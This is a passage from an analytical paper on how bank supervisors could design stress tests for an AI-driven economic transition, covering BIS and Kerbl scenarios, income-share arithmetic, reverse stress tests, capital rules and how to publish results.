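| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then falls below 2% | Falls, but less than with transformative AI | Rises, then falls below its starting level |

The demand bottleneck and Citrini's essay both start from the worry that a displaced worker is also a lost customer, but they predict opposite effects on automation. In Citrini's loop, weak sales make companies cut more staff and buy more AI. In the BIS model, companies see that fewer people will be able to afford their products and stop investing in automation, which hurts growth but slows displacement. Both responses are plausible, because a company in trouble often cuts staff to survive, while a company deciding whether to build something new will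 look closely at the size of its future market. Which response dominates could decide whether an AI recession reinforces itself, so a stress test would have to assume one response or try both.

Even the mildest AI scenario assumes that AI will permanently raise the trend rate of growth by a constant margin. According to the BIS, no technology since the Industrial Revolution has done this.

The interest rate column is useful to test designers because it shows that one model can produce both Korinek's surge in rates and Citrini's fall. Rates rise while AI makes investment more profitable and fall if customers run short of money. The scenarios also suggest that the order of these changes matters. In the bottleneck scenario, a borrower might refinance at a high rate in the early years, then lose income later, when lower rates no longer help much. Central banks might also misjudge the situation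 because AI changes supply and demand at the same time, which "blurs the cyclical signals" they rely on, according to a July 2026 BIS paper.

A bank could not run these scenarios through its credit models as they stand. They give trends over decades for output, interest rates and the division of income, but a stress test also needs quarterly figures for unemployment, house prices and each industry's performance. The Dutch team built its own five-year climate shocks for the same reason. The BIS scenarios also depend on things nobody can yet measure, including how quickly competition will reduce AI companies' profits and how fast their products and equipment will become obsolete.

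### When the economy grows and borrowers don't

In most of the climate exercises, a transition reduced economic output in the short run, and the argument was about how much. AI may well make the economy larger. The World Bank expects the growth rate the world economy can sustain to fall to about 2.2% a year this decade, from 2.8% in the 2010s and 3.6% the decade before. It thinks AI could help reverse the decline if the gains are large and widely spread, according to Digital Watch's *World Bank says AI may reshape global growth trajectory*.

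Whether a falling share of national income makes workers poorer depends largely on how fast it falls. Suppose workers' share drops from 56% to 46%, as in the Citrini scenario, while output grows by 3% a year. If the drop takes 20 years, workers as a group end up earning 48% more than at the start (1.03²⁰ × 46/56 = 1.48). If it takes three years, they earn 10% less (1.03³ × 46/56 = 0.90). A bank given only the starting and finishing shares could not tell which outcome to expect.

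Ordinary stress tests would be poorly suited to the three-year version because they are built around a fall in GDP. With output growing at 3% a year, most equations linking defaults to GDP would predict fewer defaults than usual. The designers would have to add falling wages by hand and decide how much of the country's extra income reaches borrowers.

### Scenarios without numbers, and numbers without a transition

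Kerbl's four scenarios describe how AI could hurt banks without giving loss rates, but they are more specific than the BIS scenarios about where the losses would start.

In the moderate scenario, which Kerbl took to be the situation in 2025, the main danger is a convincing fake, such as a video of a bank's distressed chief risk officer telling regulators about an unexpected loss. Someone might send it privately to a few large shareholders to make it harder to trace. In the fast scenario, which is the AI transition shock, AI improves too quickly for companies and workers to adapt, and layoffs and business failures lead to a surge in corporate and household defaults. In a third scenario, AI matches or far surpasses human experts. In the last, an "AI winter", AI either fails to raise productivity much or proves useful without making money for its developers, because competitors can copy it easily.

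Kerbl and Korinek disagree about how central banks should treat the most extreme case, the arrival of artificial general intelligence within a few years. Korinek wants officials to plan for it. Kerbl thinks that geopolitics and the problem of controlling such AI would overshadow financial stability, and that governing it is not financial regulators' job, though they should be aware of the possible effects. Kerbl seems right that a bank regulator has little to contribute to controlling superintelligent machines. But it is not obvious why mortgages and pensions would stop mattering, and somebody would have to deal with the defaults.

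For each of the other three scenarios, Kerbl recommends roughly the same protection, which is enough capital to absorb the losses and, in two of them, enough cash as well. Even if a scenario does not change the remedy, it can show which lenders need the capital. This answers supporters of existing stress tests, who could fairly ask why anyone needs four scenarios to reach one answer.

Kerbl also looked for signs of AI risk in bank share prices, much as the CRISK measure does for climate risk. The paper uses the share price of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, as a proxy for AI progress. After allowing for wider market movements, a 1% rise in Nvidia's shares was associated with a rise of only 0.021% in European bank shares and no clear change in American ones. Small European banks looked more vulnerable, as their shares did worse than expected after each of four surprising AI releases,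 from GPT-3.5 in November 2022 to DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

Four events are a small sample, and Nvidia's shares are an awkward measure of progress because they follow spending on chips. They would rise in a data-centre boom even if AI had displaced no workers. Kerbl concluded that investors had no clear view of how AI would affect banks. Supervisors therefore could not use share prices as a substitute for writing scenarios.

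Interest rates are another possible signal. Kerbl cites an argument by Chow and colleagues that rates would already be much higher if investors expected superhuman AI soon, because people who expect to become very rich, or who expect a catastrophe, save less. Long-term bond yields have risen considerably in 2026, but the ECB attributes this to inflation and worries about government debt, so the rise is weak evidence that investors expect superhuman AI soon.

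A Funcas paper from June 2026 bases four AI scenarios on real events: the 2010 "flash crash" in American shares, the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, the faulty CrowdStrike update that disabled computers around the world in July 2024, and the market turmoil of August 2024, when investors abandoned trades financed with borrowed yen. These events are good models for a failure of AI used inside finance, but none resembles a few years in which well-paid workers gradually lose their incomes.

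The ECB's November feature is most useful for measuring adoption and exposure. Besides surveys and an indicator of exposed companies, it uses data from the AI company Anthropic on how people use its chatbot, Claude. Automation, in which the system carries out tasks on its own, made up 39% of task-oriented interactions in August 2025, up from 27% in January. This measure could help supervisors because a tool that assists workers has very different consequences for a mortgage lender than one that replaces them. But it covers only one company's website, whose users may be quite unlike the average office worker.

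### How quickly a scenario goes out of date

The NGFS can revise its long-term scenarios every two years because power stations and steelworks last for decades. Companies' use of AI changes much faster. By Eurostat's measure, the share of enterprises using AI rose from about 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025.

Kerbl's paper illustrates its fast scenario with autonomous agents that can do a broad range of cognitive work, an example that is already dated. By late 2026 companies were using agents to write much of their software, but the scenario's wave of defaults had not followed. Either the defaults take longer to arrive or capability alone does not cause them. Someone designing the scenarios today would have to draw the line between "moderate" and "fast" somewhere else.

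Exposure scores go out of date for the same reason. Researchers who rated AI's abilities before it could write reliable software would have scored programmers too low, and nobody can say which occupation will be next. A steelworks' emissions, by contrast, change little from year to year.

Frequent updates would keep a scenario relevant but make its results harder to compare over time. If a bank's projected losses rose from 2% of its loans to 3%, the bank might have taken on riskier borrowers, or the supervisor might have made the scenario harsher. To tell which, the supervisor would have to run the old scenario on the new loans as well. This is a small job if the supervisor's own staff do the calculation, but it could nearly double the work if dozens of firms do their own estimates.

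### Where AI is no worse than climate, or better

The lack of historical precedent does not rule out an AI stress test. The Dutch central bank tested a sudden worldwide carbon price of $100 a tonne, which no government had ever imposed. It assumed the shock and used ordinary models to estimate the effects. Designers of AI stress tests could do the same, and they would need to be equally frank that they chose the size of the shock.

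The AI disappointment shock has some historical precedent. The BIS compares the present boom with the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s, the enthusiasm for electrification in the late 1920s and the dotcom boom. In each case, a real technological breakthrough attracted more money than its commercial returns could justify, and investment eventually fell and brought on a recession. These episodes can guide assumptions about falls in investment, but they are less useful for assumptions about displaced workers.

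Both kinds of transition also hit some industries much harder than others, which is the main reason supervisors had to go beyond the usual recession scenario for climate. An AI stress test needs finer detail, because the gap between a vulnerable software company and a secure one may be wider than the gap between two coal mines. But in both cases, lenders with the same total of loans can have very different losses.

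The time horizon of a stress test suits AI better than climate. Much of the lending that the Bank of England tested would have ended long before its climate scenarios did. In Kerbl's fast scenario and Korinek's rapid one, the damage occurs while today's loans are still outstanding. A test could therefore cover five years, assume fixed balance sheets without being too unrealistic, and leave the BIS paths, which run to 2060, to economists.

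A short horizon also makes a scenario easier to check. Nobody will know until 2050 whether the Bank of England's climate paths for that year were accurate. If an AI scenario has advertising agencies losing a third of their revenue by 2028, supervisors can check that year whether it was roughly right and whether the companies that lost revenue were the ones that had trouble with their debts.

Finding the exposed loans may also be no harder than it was for climate risk, at least among loans to companies. Direct lending funds, the main private credit lenders, have quadrupled their lending to the AI and information technology industries in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios, according to the BIS. Software companies increasingly borrow from several private credit lenders at once. That concentrates the risk, but supervisors could also ask different lenders about the same company and compare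 their answers, as they did with carbon-intensive borrowers.

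## What supervisors could do with the results

Before running an AI exercise, supervisors should be able to name a result that would change what they do. They could use the results to collect better data, question how lenders manage risk, prepare a public response, limit lending to one kind of borrower, or set capital requirements. Each of these needs stronger evidence than the one before, because a mistake would do more harm. Asking for data that isn't needed wastes some staff time, but an unnecessary capital requirement can reduce lending to healthy companies.

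### Data and questions

A supervisor can justify asking lenders for new information about their borrowers only if it shows that the information would substantially change the loss estimate. It can test this by running the same scenario twice, first assuming that 10% of a bank's mortgage customers work in the affected occupations and then that 30% do. If the estimated loss hardly changes, the supervisor doesn't need to ask the bank for its customers' occupations. The scenario has to be plausible, but the supervisor doesn't need to estimate its probability.

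British climate policy offers a model for such requests. *PS25/25* (2025), a policy statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), lets firms buy data from outside providers but expects them to consider asking customers directly if important gaps remain. The PRA had proposed that firms use cautious substitutes for missing data, but after a consultation it asked only for appropriate ones. That change would make sense for AI too, because a cautious substitute might treat every office worker as at risk, which would not help a lender tell its customers apart.

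A supervisor can also question a bank's risk management without knowing how likely a scenario is. It needs evidence that the bank's reasoning is poor, such as projected defaults that stay the same however many customers lose their jobs. The PRA expects firms to record material climate risks in a register, decide how much of each they will accept, and understand the assumptions behind their scenarios. It gave them six months to review their practices and plan improvements. Supervisors could ask a bank's board to do the same for AI without prescribing a loss figure.

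The ECB has gone further. After its 2022 climate stress test, it gave every participating bank individual feedback and required them to act on it (ECB, 2022). After a wider review that year, it sent banks letters with deadlines. When banks missed these, it issued legally binding decisions with penalties for each day of delay. The Spanish bank ABANCA had to pay €187,650 (ECB, 2025), and Crédit Agricole €7.55 million for a delay of 75 days, or about €100,000 a day (ECB, 2026). The ECB penalised both banks for not properly assessing which climate risks were material to them, not for having large projected losses. The stress test was only one step in a process that began with guidance in 2020, but it shows that an exploratory exercise can have consequences without a new capital requirement.

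### Plans and limits

To plan a public response, the government needs evidence of which problems lenders cannot solve themselves and how much a particular measure would help. If an AI scenario showed that a pause in mortgage payments would only postpone most of the defaults, for instance, the government would know to prepare something else. It can make cheap preparations, such as drafting the rules for a payment pause, without knowing how likely the scenario is, but it needs at least a rough probability before spending billions in advance.

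The Bank of England planned to share the lessons of its climate exercise with the government. Banks and insurers had told it they could prepare better if climate policy were clear. Lenders planning for AI would have the same difficulty, since their losses depend on what support displaced workers receive. A central bank can estimate how different kinds of support would affect loan losses and leave the choice to elected politicians.

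A concentration limit caps how much a lender can have at stake in one industry, region or other group of borrowers. To justify one, supervisors need evidence that the group's loans would fail together and that lenders can tell who belongs to the group. A scenario can then help set the size of the limit. Suppose a lender has £1.5 billion of capital above its requirement and is willing to lose a fifth of that, £300 million, on software loans. In the first stage of the ECB's private credit simulation, software loans lose 24% of their value, so the limit would be £1.25 billion. If they lost 12%, it would be £2.5 billion.

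Supervisors cannot tell from the scenario how much profit a lender should give up to avoid a shock that may never come. The PRA largely leaves such choices to firms, which have to consider whether a material climate risk needs its own limit or fits within a broader one. Limits can also do harm if many lenders adopt them at once, as the Bank of England warned about lenders' plans to withdraw from carbon-intensive industries. A strict limit on software loans could ruin companies that might have adapted to AI if they could have refinanced.

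### The capital question

The Bank of England announced before its climate exercise that it would not use the results to set capital requirements or tie any firm's projected losses directly to required actions, although the findings could inform its general policy. But on the day the results came out, Sam Woods, who then ran the PRA, said that the response would have been "quite different" if the exercise had revealed a fundamental threat to firms' solvency. In *Climate Capital*, Woods (2022) concluded that transition costs did not clearly require a fundamental change in capital requirements.

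The ECB's *FAQs for the 2022 climate risk stress test* explains that the test had no direct effect on capital, but its findings fed into the scores that supervisors give each bank, which can affect the bank's capital requirement. A bank with weak risk management could therefore face a higher requirement even though supervisors had not used its projected climate losses to calculate one.

Supervisors would have to estimate a scenario's probability to convert its losses directly into a capital requirement. Suppose an AI scenario would cost a bank £2 billion, and regulators want banks to hold enough capital for any loss likely to occur at least once in 1,000 years. Even if two supervisors agreed on every detail of the scenario, one who expected it once in 100 years would make the bank hold £2 billion against it, while one who expected it once in 5,000 years would require nothing.

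Regulators set capital from ordinary stress tests without knowing exact probabilities, but they have past recessions for comparison. Many analytical tools rely on past data, so they may become less useful just when supervisors most need to look ahead. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, calls this a "risk assessment paradox" in *Evidence-based supervision* (2025).

Grünbichler (2026), in *The ECB's geopolitical stress test needs a price*, takes a stricter view of geopolitical risk, which is also hard to quantify. He argues that only a market can determine what insurance against geopolitical losses should cost, and that no such market exists. His objection is a fair warning against treating a scenario's loss as the right amount of extra capital, though applied to all risks it would rule out capital requirements for many that nobody trades.

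An exercise could still reveal a fault in the capital rules. Woods gave the example of calculations that look only one year ahead, which work badly for climate change because the risk builds up over time. They might also work badly for an AI income shock, and a scenario can show whether they would miss most of the defaults. If so, regulators would have a reason to review the rule, but they would need other evidence to decide how much capital to add.

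Supervisors should also be clear that capital requirements are for protecting banks, not for steering the economy. Woods thought capital could protect banks from the consequences of climate change but was a poor tool for tackling the causes. He noted that when the EU reduced capital requirements for loans to small businesses, there was little sign that lending increased. There is little reason to expect changes in capital requirements to do much to slow automation or save jobs, and they could leave banks with too little capital or too much.

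### Starting from the failure

A reverse stress test avoids some of these problems by starting from a firm's failure, or a large loss of capital, and working back to the events that could cause it. The supervisor does not have to choose a single scenario or decide how likely it is, and each lender has to identify its own weaknesses.

The largest recent example is the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026). The ECB asked each of 110 banks to devise a geopolitical scenario that would reduce its capital ratio by at least three percentage points. Over the previous 15 to 20 years, the median fall in EU countries whose banks lost capital in a given year was about 2.25 to 2.5 points, so the target was severe but had some historical basis. Banks could assume that interest rates would change, but could count only on government support that was already approved. About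 a fifth of the banks chose a larger loss than the ECB required.

Every bank therefore reached a large loss by design, and the useful information was how each bank reached it. Some needed much larger shocks than others. That could mean that their loans were safer or that their models were barely sensitive to shocks, and the ECB would need to examine the models to know which. In some banks' projections, loan losses fell when they should have risen.

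To limit the damage, about 59% of the banks said they would suspend or reduce dividends, 50% would reduce or stop new business, and 40% would sell loans or other assets. Many of these plans looked reasonable for one bank but would work less well if all the banks tried them at once. The ECB also considered it a weakness that several banks expected little strain on their cash despite the heavy loss of capital.

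The ECB limited the extra work for banks by letting the exercise replace a reverse stress test they already had to produce that year. It ruled out any change to its capital guidance, the extra capital it advises banks to hold, but said governance weaknesses could affect banks' binding capital requirements.

Banks that write their own scenarios may choose dangers that are already familiar. In *Crisis?*, Pielichata (2026) reported that some banks concentrated mainly on tariffs and only about a quarter explicitly mentioned a conflict in the Middle East. However, the ECB pointed out that it had asked for the scenario most relevant to each bank, not the most likely one. Cyber attacks were on 86 banks' lists of operational risks, so a request for an "AI scenario" could easily produce dozens about hacking. To learn about the AI transition shock, a supervisor would have to specify that the losses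 begin with borrowers' incomes or revenues.

When the PRA proposed reverse stress tests for climate risk, some firms raised a different objection. They argued that they would learn little from a scenario in which climate alone ruins a bank, and that it would be better to add climate to their existing reverse tests. The PRA now lets firms vary the main assumptions of a scenario instead, which the consultancy Hymans Robertson considered sensible. Supervisors could avoid the same objection to an AI reverse test by combining lost incomes with an ordinary recession.

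### How far office incomes would have to fall

Take an invented lender with £50 billion of risk-weighted assets and £40 billion of mortgages to office workers. Its capital is three percentage points above its requirement, which gives it a buffer of £1.5 billion. AI then forces some of these borrowers into jobs at half their previous pay, so if half of them are affected, average office income falls by 25%. The loss is:

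£40 billion × share of borrowers affected × share of those who default × share of each defaulted loan lost

If half are affected, a quarter of those default and the lender loses 30% of each defaulted loan, the loss is £40 billion × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.3 = £1.5 billion, which uses up the buffer. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions. In the last column, losses on other loans during a recession have already used £0.9 billion of the buffer.

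| Affected borrowers who default | Share of each defaulted loan lost | Fall in office income that exhausts the buffer | The same, after a recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | 50% | 20% |
| 25% | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 15% | 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 30% | 12.5% | 5% |

At one extreme, every office worker would have to move to half pay, so the supervisor could reasonably turn to other risks. At the other, one in ten moving to half pay would be enough. Loss rates of 15% and 30% are both worth considering, because they are close to those in Anderson and Kogler's American mortgage study, the first without their AI shock and the second with it. The supervisor can narrow the range by studying household savings and house prices, which is easier than predicting how many jobs AI will replace.

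The example leaves out the lender's earnings, which would help absorb losses, and its loans to companies that AI might harm. If losses used up the buffer, the lender would still have the capital that regulators require, so it would not be insolvent. But it would probably have to stop paying dividends and might lend less.

### What to publish

Publishing what a lender might lose could help investors price its shares and bonds. But people may read an official scenario of mass job loss as a forecast. The Bank of England described its climate scenarios as "not forecasts". Citrini attached a similar warning to its essay, but share prices still fell after it was published. A central bank's scenario would carry more authority, so the reaction could be stronger.

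Publishing each firm's results would put the most pressure on weak lenders, but it would require comparable estimates. In the British climate exercise, lenders' loss estimates for the same company differed by a factor of ten. A ranking based on such numbers could reward the most optimistic bank. Banks that knew they would be named would also have more reason to choose mild assumptions.

Supervisors can avoid naming firms by publishing only totals, but totals can hide a serious problem. If ten lenders of equal size lose 1% of their loans on average, each may have lost 1%, or one may have lost 10% and the others nothing. Publishing the range of results helps to reveal such differences, and the Bank of England said before its climate exercise that it might do so. In its report on the geopolitical exercise, the ECB used a coloured chart with one unnamed column for each bank to show how widely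 the shocks varied.

Publishing only the methods would let researchers check the calculations and rerun them with other assumptions. But it would do little to prevent alarm, because the methods include the scenario. Newspapers could report that the central bank had modelled 12% unemployment, but not that most lenders would survive it.

Supervisors would probably do best to publish the methods, totals and anonymous ranges from a first AI exercise, and to give each firm its own results privately. Several scenarios, including one in which AI raises most people's incomes, would be harder to mistake for a forecast than a single disaster scenario. A reverse test could also help, because a finding that incomes would have to fall by 25% before a lender failed describes the lender's strength rather than the future. The disadvantage of keeping firms' results private is that investors in the weakest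 lender would learn little, so the supervisor would have to make sure that the lender acted on its feedback.

### When to revise the scenario

The Bank of England published its climate results 17 months after the date of the balance sheets they described. Such a delay matters little for a 30-year scenario, but companies' use of AI changes so quickly that the results of an AI exercise could be out of date when published.

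Supervisors could update the AI assumptions and loan data every year but keep the method unchanged for longer, so that they could compare results. The thresholds from a reverse test should stay valid for longer than a forecast of job losses, because they depend on the lender's loans, its capital, house prices and borrowers' savings. New AI systems may change how soon a 10% fall in office income seems likely without changing what it would cost the lender.

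A fixed publication date would also help. If a central bank revised its scenario only when its staff became worried, each revision would look like a warning. If it published on the same date every year, the publication itself would surprise no one, whether the new scenario was milder or more severe. Its staff could still run new calculations privately whenever the evidence changed.
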